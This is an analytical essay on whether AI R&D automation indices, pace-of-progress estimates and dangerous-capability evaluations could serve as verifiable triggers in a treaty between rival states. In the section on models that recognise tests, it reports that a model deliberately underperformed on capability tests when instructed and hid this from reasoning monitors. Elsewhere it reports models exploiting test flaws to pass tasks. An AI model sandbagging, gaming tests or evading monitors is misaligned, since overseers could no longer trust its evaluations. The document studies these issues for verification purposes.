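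Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, measures how much of the company's research and development AI leads. It uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Anthropic rated its work from internal records such as Slack messages. In August, AI led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

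The rise is too large for modest rating errors to explain, but its meaning is less clear. Suppose Anthropic's staff did 100 projects in February and the same 100 in August, while AI led another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before. AI would then lead 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, without having taken over any human work or necessarily having found anything important. The same 26% could also mean that AI now leads a quarter of the projects that matter most. To tell these cases apart, B would need to know how Anthropic divides its work into tasks and how much weight it gives each one.

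Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two further weaknesses that the company acknowledges: there is no standard method, and using AI to judge AI-produced work carries risks. Other developers could publish similar figures, but each would presumably choose its own tasks and ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plans to let outside evaluators working inside the firm monitor the index. The company also expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down, which makes the index awkward as a trigger because reaching an agreement would change the signal.

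OpenAI made a different kind of claim in *Research acceleration*, a post from early September that Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a claim is either true or false on a given date, so it can't show how fast automation is growing. OpenAI also set the goal itself and decided when it had met it. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam is more sceptical and reads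 OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

### The pace of progress

Neither the code figures nor the index shows how fast a state could pull ahead between inspections. A more direct measure compares how fast a company's models are improving with how fast they improved in an earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt at this comparison so far. According to a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

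METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, and found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that the pace on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled, although METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Taken at face value, this means Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

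METR is also confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This is a serious problem for using computing power as a signal. If B had watched Anthropic's data centres and perfectly estimated every training run, it would have seen nothing unusual in the year the company's pace doubled.

The figure of 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes, so it depends heavily on the earlier one. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the index had risen by 10 points a year before and 19 after, the ratio would be 1.9, but with a more normal earlier rate of 13 points, it would be about 1.5. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or the company tunes its models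 to the tests less than others do. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster than on other tasks.

Anthropic's own estimates have varied as well. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. It considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but still thought a speedup above 2 was plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a September estimate of at least 1.5 from the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5.

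| Estimate of Anthropic's pace, 2026 | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August (Brinsa) | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report (Brinsa) | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September (thezvi) | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card (Infobae) | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate, including unreleased models (Infobae) | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimate for all developers (Bot Mutiny) | 1.4 |

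Suppose A and B had agreed that level 2 would begin when the pace doubled. No estimate in the table clearly reaches that trigger, but most don't clearly rule it out. B would cite the private report and A the public one. The 1.7 and 1.9 figures differ because METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models, so the result also depends on whether the measurer knows such models exist.

Something similar is already happening with a trigger Anthropic set for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of the report and the policy. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. In a statement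 carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

Employees' own estimates are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with another model. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had answered casually and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had raised similar objections in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, where it criticised the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey and cited its own earlier research on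 how badly people judge such gains.

### The length of task that AI can complete

METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, doesn't require access to a company's records. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the system and fits a curve relating the system's success to task length.

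When a time-horizon trigger is reached depends heavily on the success rate it requires. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. On METR's type of curve, this means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Anthropic has estimated that horizons double roughly every four months. If both horizons grew at that rate, a trigger set at 4 hours 49 minutes would be reached nearly fourteen months later at 80% than at 50%.

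How evaluators count cheating can matter almost as much. Suppose a system attempts twenty tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves eight legitimately, fails eight, and gets the right result in the other four by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its success rate is 40% if those four count as failures, 50% if they are discarded, and 60% if they count as successes. With a curve as steep as Opus 4.5's, the corresponding horizons are about 8, 16 and 32 hours, so the treatment of four runs can change the estimate by a factor of four. In June 2026, METR found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how cheating was counted, and it did not consider the figures robust.

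The time-horizon measure is also running out of tasks hard enough to test new systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper end of what its tasks can measure. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. A trigger has to fall within the range a test can measure, so A and B would need to commission harder tasks years ahead and agree on how to link the new results to the old ones. Even then, as Anthropic points out, public tests can't measure how much AI is speeding up its own development.

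### The records an outsider would need

These measures can't be converted into one another. AI could write nearly all of a company's code while leading none of its research, and a system with a 16-hour horizon might contribute little if people lacked the time to check its work. The measures also cover different months and different sets of models. A and B would have to choose one, fix its definition and obtain the records behind it, because no one can recalculate a published percentage without them.

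| Measure | Recent figure | Records needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | More than 80%, May 2026 | The code and its authorship, what staff later deleted, and time spent on review |
| Share of work led by AI | 26%, August 2026 | A full list of tasks, the weight of each, the raters' instructions, and human and agent hours |
| Pace of progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate, October 2026 | Dated scores for all models, including unreleased ones, and training computation by stage |
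| Length of task completed | At least 16 hours, Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts of every attempt, human completion times and the rule on cheating |

Companies have published little about the automation of AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judges the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast this automation, and describes it as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". CSET wants new indicators and more systematic collection of existing ones.

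METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider can get much further. According to thezvi, METR saw scores for internal models, training computation in many areas, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal documents on research that AI did by itself. Some of these records of automation would also have helped to estimate $g$ and so to keep a computing threshold up to date. But the public version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That objection would be much stronger if the reader were a rival government.

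A and B may not need all of it. Anthropic withheld details of what was driving its progress but let METR publish an estimate of the pace. For a rule about inspections, the pace matters more than its causes. If A's models start to improve twice as fast, whether because of AI, better staff or luck, B has about half as long to discover a violation before it leads to the same gain. The causes matter for predicting whether the pace will rise further, but the states could leave that prediction to their own analysts. A trigger based on pace would require A to disclose dated test scores for all its models. Those scores reveal much less about how to build the models, but B would still have to be satisfied that the tests had shown what each model could do.

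## Dangerous-capability test results as a signal

Dated test scores would show B how fast A's models are improving, but B mostly wants to know what those models could do to B. Dangerous-capability tests measure this more directly, sometimes with a safe substitute for the harmful task. Most cover cyber attacks or help with biological and chemical weapons. Others cover a model's ability to act without supervision, including carrying out long projects alone (which METR's time horizons measure) and evading monitoring.

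### A cyber test from design to verdict

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes one such test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers its work on the Anthropic model in April 2026.

Many of AISI's older tests were puzzles that required one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across several machines. So AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete them. The network has no active defenders, and attackers are not penalized for setting off alarms.

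AISI then elicited the model's capabilities by telling it to attack, giving it access to the network and letting it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Evaluators can also write a better *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory) or train the model further on similar tasks. Any of these steps can raise the score, and there is no natural stopping point. Mythos Preview was still getting further into the network as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve with more tokens.

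AISI then scored the attempts by the number of steps completed and by whether the model captured the whole network. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and captured the network in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never captured it. Mythos Preview was a moderate improvement in steps completed, but it was also the first model to capture the whole network in this test.

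In the last stage, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but that nobody could say for sure whether it could beat good defences. If A and B had written their trigger with power grids in mind, they would have to decide whether an undefended office network was similar enough to count, and running the same test more often wouldn't help them decide.

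### Three attempts in ten, then six

In May, AISI tested a newer *checkpoint* (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint captured the network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

If the treaty's trigger were a 50% success rate, the April result (3 successes in 10) would fall below it and the May result (6 in 10) above it. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the April result and from about 26% to 88% for the May result. If the two versions were equally good, results at least this far apart would occur about 37% of the time.

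A treaty shouldn't depend on that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between true rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version. A treaty could instead use a trigger that needs less precision, such as at least one complete capture in ten attempts. Both versions of Mythos Preview met that condition, and a model with a true success rate of 30% would meet it 97% of the time. This trigger also reflects the danger better, since an attacker who fails can usually try again.

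The two results also came from different models that were both called Claude Mythos Preview. AISI points out that capability can jump without a new release. If a treaty required one test per named model, A could submit an early checkpoint and keep training. The states would therefore also have to agree on when a changed model counts as a new one.

### "It can" and "it cannot"

If State A's system takes control of a computer network while scientists from both states watch, they have little reason to dispute that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the system may lack the ability or the evaluators may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore calls its test results a lower bound on what the model might do.

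The effect on two rivals is easy to calculate. Let $e$ be the chance that the evaluators' elicitation brings out a capability the system really has, and $f$ the chance of a false success. Starting from even odds,

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{e}{e+f}, \qquad P(\text{capable} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{1-e}{(1-e)+(1-f)}.$$

The table uses a false-positive rate of $f = 1\%$. This is lower than in the earlier example of a distrusted test because scientists can replay a successful attack.

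| Chance that elicitation is good enough, $e$ | Probability of the capability after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 50% | 98% | 34% |
| 20% | 95% | 45% |

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, A and B can agree that it has the capability even if they disagree sharply about the quality of the elicitation. If the model fails, whichever of them trusts the elicitation is nearly reassured, while the other barely changes its view.

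In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems first. In May, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. That doesn't prove the earlier version could have done it, but a government that had taken the April failure as proof of inability would have been reassured for only about a month.

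Successes need checking too, because a model may succeed partly from memory. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI found that in one task the model couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then made a new set of tasks from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor. Evaluators could find the problem because the record of a success shows how the system did it, whereas the record of a failure shows only what the system tried.

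A rival can accept evidence that a system has a capability far more readily than evidence that it lacks one, so some treaty clauses are much easier to operate than others. Moving from level 1 to level 2 requires a system to succeed at a test. Moving back, or cancelling a date already fixed for level 2, requires evidence of inability. For those clauses, A and B could replace "the system cannot do this" with "the system did not do this in an agreed number of attempts, with agreed tools and an agreed budget", and let that finding expire after a few months. B would then only have to believe that the evaluators had made the agreed effort, not that the capability was absent.

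### How software changed one model's score

The choice of harness alone can determine whether a model reaches a trigger. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests general reasoning rather than dangerous capabilities by having a system work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, in results published on the same day.

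The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and with it the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
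| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000, so a larger budget would have been a poor substitute for the right harness. Astra would have reached a trigger set between 63% and 99% with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness.

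ARC Prize regards both scores as valid for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, which A and B would want for tracking the pace of progress. But an attacker would use whatever worked best, so a trigger based on danger should use the higher score. Evaluators then depend on the developer to know which features produce that score. An evaluator from B who didn't know about OpenAI's features might have reported 62.7% in good faith.

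OpenAI had learned the same lesson from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the model's low scores puzzled the company until it changed how the model kept its reasoning and handled long conversations. Readers can also misinterpret test results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with a 7.8% score for GPT-5.6 Sol that came from the Standard harness. Officials reading a summary during a dispute could easily make the same mistake.

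### A trial with people in a laboratory

In biology, the danger is usually that a model helps a person cause harm, so a direct test has to include people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Its 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the rest could use only the internet.

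The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference ($P = 0.759$). The AI group did somewhat better at cell culture and tended to get further through each task. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

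A could cite this as evidence that AI gives novices no significant help. B could answer that the same trial is compatible with AI more than doubling the odds of success. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. Elicitation was also limited, since participants had four hours of training in using the models and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

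The trial also tested models that were old by the time the paper appeared. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February, when AISI was estimating that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete doubled every 4.7 months. Trials like this are probably the best check on whether results from written biology tests carry over to practice, but they're too slow to serve as the trigger for adjusting verification.

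### How companies turn results into levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already contain something like triggers: capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. The companies define these levels, run most of the tests and decide when a model has reached one.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches "Critical", the company's highest capability level, in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it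 paused internal work that lacked stricter security. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached the level.

Most of the evidence behind that declaration showed what Astra could do. In tests that OpenAI's experts supervised without giving advice, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests, and Astra solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges.

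These findings are compatible because the two teams used different targets. OpenAI still had to decide whether its successes amounted to "many" systems, and a host state facing inspectors would dispute that word. The state could accept that Astra broke into the browser but deny that Astra had reached the level.

Judgement matters even more in OpenAI's biology tests. The company compares a model's scores with thresholds mostly based on experts' performance to decide whether the model might help novices make known weapons. But its models refuse some dangerous questions that they might be able to answer, so OpenAI also calculates the score with every refusal counted as a success.

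| Biology test of GPT-6 Astra | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra passes two of the four thresholds on unadjusted scores and three on adjusted scores. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. It treats Astra as "High" in biology, one level below Critical, and describes this as a precaution. It chose provisional thresholds for some tests of the Critical level after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, whose identities a rival state would want to know.

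Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached CB-2, which would require it to stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June, Anthropic had called the same judgement about Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

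"CB-2 not reached" is therefore a claim about what the model cannot do. In an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that this claim rests mostly on the model's failures in exercises with experts and non-experts, where it fell short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical advice. That evidence may well be good enough for a company choosing its own safeguards, but a rival state would ask how hard the participants had tried and what tools they had used.

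The company can also reword the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and later to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but even if it is, no state could let its rival unilaterally clarify a trigger while a model was close to meeting it.

Both companies have sometimes acted without proof of danger. OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it had a positive finding, and Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 records that the company gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. A treaty could also use "cannot rule out" as its trigger. But a company that does this restricts only itself, while A would have to admit B's inspectors because nobody had shown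 that a dangerous capability was absent. A would probably accept such a trigger only if level 2 were fairly mild.

Companies do not always have a reason to play down alarming test results, because those results also make a model look impressive. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview partly because sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's cyber abilities.

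### Models that recognise tests

The discussion so far assumes that the system is trying to succeed. OpenAI reports that its models sometimes reason about how they will be graded or monitored, and it lists awareness of being tested as one limit on what its evaluations of Astra can establish. A model that recognises a test might behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

OpenAI also checked whether Astra could underperform on purpose. When instructed to do so, Astra lowered its results on capability tests, and it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding this from the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, these results show that it can underperform, but not that it did so of its own accord in the tests that set its levels.

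That ability is enough to worry B, whatever B believes about a model's own motives, because A's developer could instruct the model to do badly or train it to do badly on anything that resembled the agreed test. Suppose elicitation works 90% of the time when the system isn't holding back, but B sees a 30% chance that it would deliberately hold back. The effective value of $e$ then falls to 63%. After a failure, the probability that the system has the capability is 27% instead of 9%, while after a success it is still 98%. More attempts wouldn't help much, because a system that is holding back will do so every time. B would want to inspect how A had trained and instructed the model before accepting any negative result.

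### What a rival's scientists would need to see

Hong and colleagues offer a good starting point for a test report. They registered their trial publicly before it began, and registered their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned people to the two groups, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Someone testing an AI model could likewise fix the tasks, budget and pass mark beforehand and not tell the scorers whose model they were scoring. The report to both states should contain at least the following.

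- **The system:** the exact checkpoint, when the developer saved it, whether its safeguards were on, and how the developer had trained and instructed it.
- **The task:** what the system had to do, which real-world defences were missing, how people perform on it, and why the answers are unlikely to have been in the training data.
- **The elicitation:** the harness, tools, prompts, any extra training, the computing budget and the hours that skilled staff spent trying to raise the score.
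- **The attempts:** the outcome and transcript of every one, the rules on cheating and refusals, and confidence intervals.
- **The verdict:** who set the pass mark, when and on what grounds, and any disagreement among the evaluators.
- **Deliberate underperformance:** what the evaluators did to look for it, and how often those checks catch it when they know it is there.

Some transcripts will contain secrets or working attacks, so the states would need a way to examine them without copying them. A negative result should also come with a graph of the score against the computing budget. If the score levelled off well before the limit, B has some reason to think that a larger budget wouldn't have changed the outcome. AISI's graph for Mythos Preview was still rising at 100 million tokens, so a failure at that budget would have been weak evidence of what the model could do with 200 million.

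## Who could do the measuring

However complete a test report is, B must still decide how far to trust the people who wrote it. They might work for the developer of A's system, for a government institute in A, B or a third state, for a private evaluator, or for an international body. The table roughly rates each as the measurer of a system in A, the host state.

| Measurer | Access to the system | Technical skill | Independence from A | Likely acceptance |
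|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete, including unreleased models | Highest | None | Low in B, except for results that hurt the developer |
| A's institute | Good, if the developer cooperates | Good in a few countries | None | Low in B |
| B's institute | Full for published models, otherwise whatever A allows | Good, but it knows A's software less well | Complete | High in B, low in A |
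| A third state's institute | Full for published models, otherwise whatever A or the developer allows | Good at the UK's AISI | Depends on its alliances | Moderate, if neither side sees it as the other's ally |
| A private evaluator | Anything from the public service to months inside the company | High, but with few staff | Limited if it works under A's laws | Low to moderate in B |
| An international body | Whatever the treaty allows | It would have to recruit | High, if A doesn't control it | Potentially the highest in both |

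A controls the system and most of the people who know it well, so a measurer rarely has both good access and independence. The exception is an *open-weight* model, whose parameters the developer has published. B can download and test it without asking A. The United States has done this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### The American evaluations of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, carried out the tests and published its first results in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some private. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards,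 DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates", which gave Chinese officials little reason to read further.

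The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published in May, was more technical. CAISI ran the published weights on cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and used nine benchmarks in five fields. It then put all the results on one scale with a method from educational testing. The method gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, choosing the values that best fit the results if the chance of success is

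$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with models only about two months old.

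Most of that six-month difference seems to come from the choice of tests. On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of only 4 percentage points. On the other three, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report, it trailed by an average of 35. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and two of those three benchmarks are the only ones in their fields, so the three carry half the weight. The average gap is 20 points if fields are weighted equally and 14 if benchmarks are. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, ±28 points on its ability scale, doesn't account for the choice of tests or how they are weighted.

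None of this means that CAISI rigged the comparison. It reports that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand, and it had good reason to include hard private tests. Developers are less likely to have trained on them, and the easier public tests barely separate the models (all four in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90% on every mathematics test). CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which it would probably have left out if it reported only what its government wanted to hear.

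CAISI's result, like the Standard harness scores on ARC-AGI-3, compares models on equal terms and doesn't show the most V4 Pro can do. CAISI's budget for cyber tasks was one million tokens, weighted by its own formula, while AISI's limit for Mythos Preview was 100 million.

### What open weights settled

To repeat CAISI's comparison, a sceptic would need the DeepSeek model, the American models and the tests. DeepSeek's weights are public, so a Chinese laboratory could check V4 Pro's score on any public test. To check that it was running the model correctly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so a Chinese developer and an American government body agree on at least one result.

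However, the weights of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are secret, and so are two of the three tests that produced most of the gap. A sceptic in Beijing could therefore confirm most of the scores on tests where DeepSeek did well, but few on tests where it did badly. If CAISI published the secret tests, developers could train on them.

Chinese officials' responses to other American claims suggest that they would question the motive for a measurement before they questioned its method. In September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless, according to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson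 Mao Ning urged Washington not to make such accusations but said she hadn't read the specific reports. A month later, she was asked about reports that the US government had told its agencies to stop using DeepSeek, and she objected to politicising trade and technology, according to IT之家's *外交部回应美政府要求机构停用 DeepSeek* (2026).

These statements answered political accusations, so they are imperfect evidence of how Beijing would treat a test score. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, also complained that the distillation advisory offered no evidence. That complaint would be harder to make about CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, which includes scores, settings and a statistical method. But a good method may not be enough if the reader objects to the test's purpose. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, carries a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington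 think tank that wants the Commerce Department to assess major Chinese models within 72 hours of release. The site's introduction calls the report a product of "confrontational" thinking, meant to justify suppressing China.

Independent critics in the West also have doubts. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's graph shows the American lead growing while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. AISI, a third state's institute, has found a smaller lead. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that AISI put Chinese developers six to ten months behind in 2025 but only about four months behind in some cases by July 2026.

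AISI looked mainly at cyber capabilities and newer models, so it may not disagree with CAISI. Still, a close ally of the United States published a figure that Washington presumably liked less than its own, which is some evidence that a third state's institute can be independent in practice.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent. That resembles the 4-point gap on six of CAISI's benchmarks, though it sounds incompatible with a gap of eight months. Two states could agree on every score and still disagree about who is ahead, and by how much, unless they had also agreed on which tests to use and how to weight them.

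Open weights therefore settled whether CAISI had tested the right model and let outsiders check part of the result. They didn't change the choice of tests or the distrust of CAISI. They also help only with testing Chinese models, because the leading American models are closed. A 2026 order under US export rules barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. If China's institutes can't test American models as freely as CAISI tests Chinese ones, Beijing would be right to call the arrangement one-sided.

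### Expertise without authority

If governments were to measure AI capabilities for each other regularly, each would need an institute that could test a model well and speak for its state. Asia Society argues that neither the United States nor China has one. It calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test advanced models have little power.

| Function | United States | China |
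|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | CAISI; the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutes |
| Security | National Security Agency and other cyber and intelligence agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the armed forces |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
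| Talks with the other side | Treasury and State Departments | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Control over release | No settled owner; testing is voluntary | Cyberspace Administration, through registration of AI services |

CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their models. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a task force under CAISI that draws on several departments, including Defense and Energy. The task force receives models with few or no safeguards, which improves elicitation because refusals no longer lower the scores. But CAISI can't block a release, and the companies take part voluntarily.

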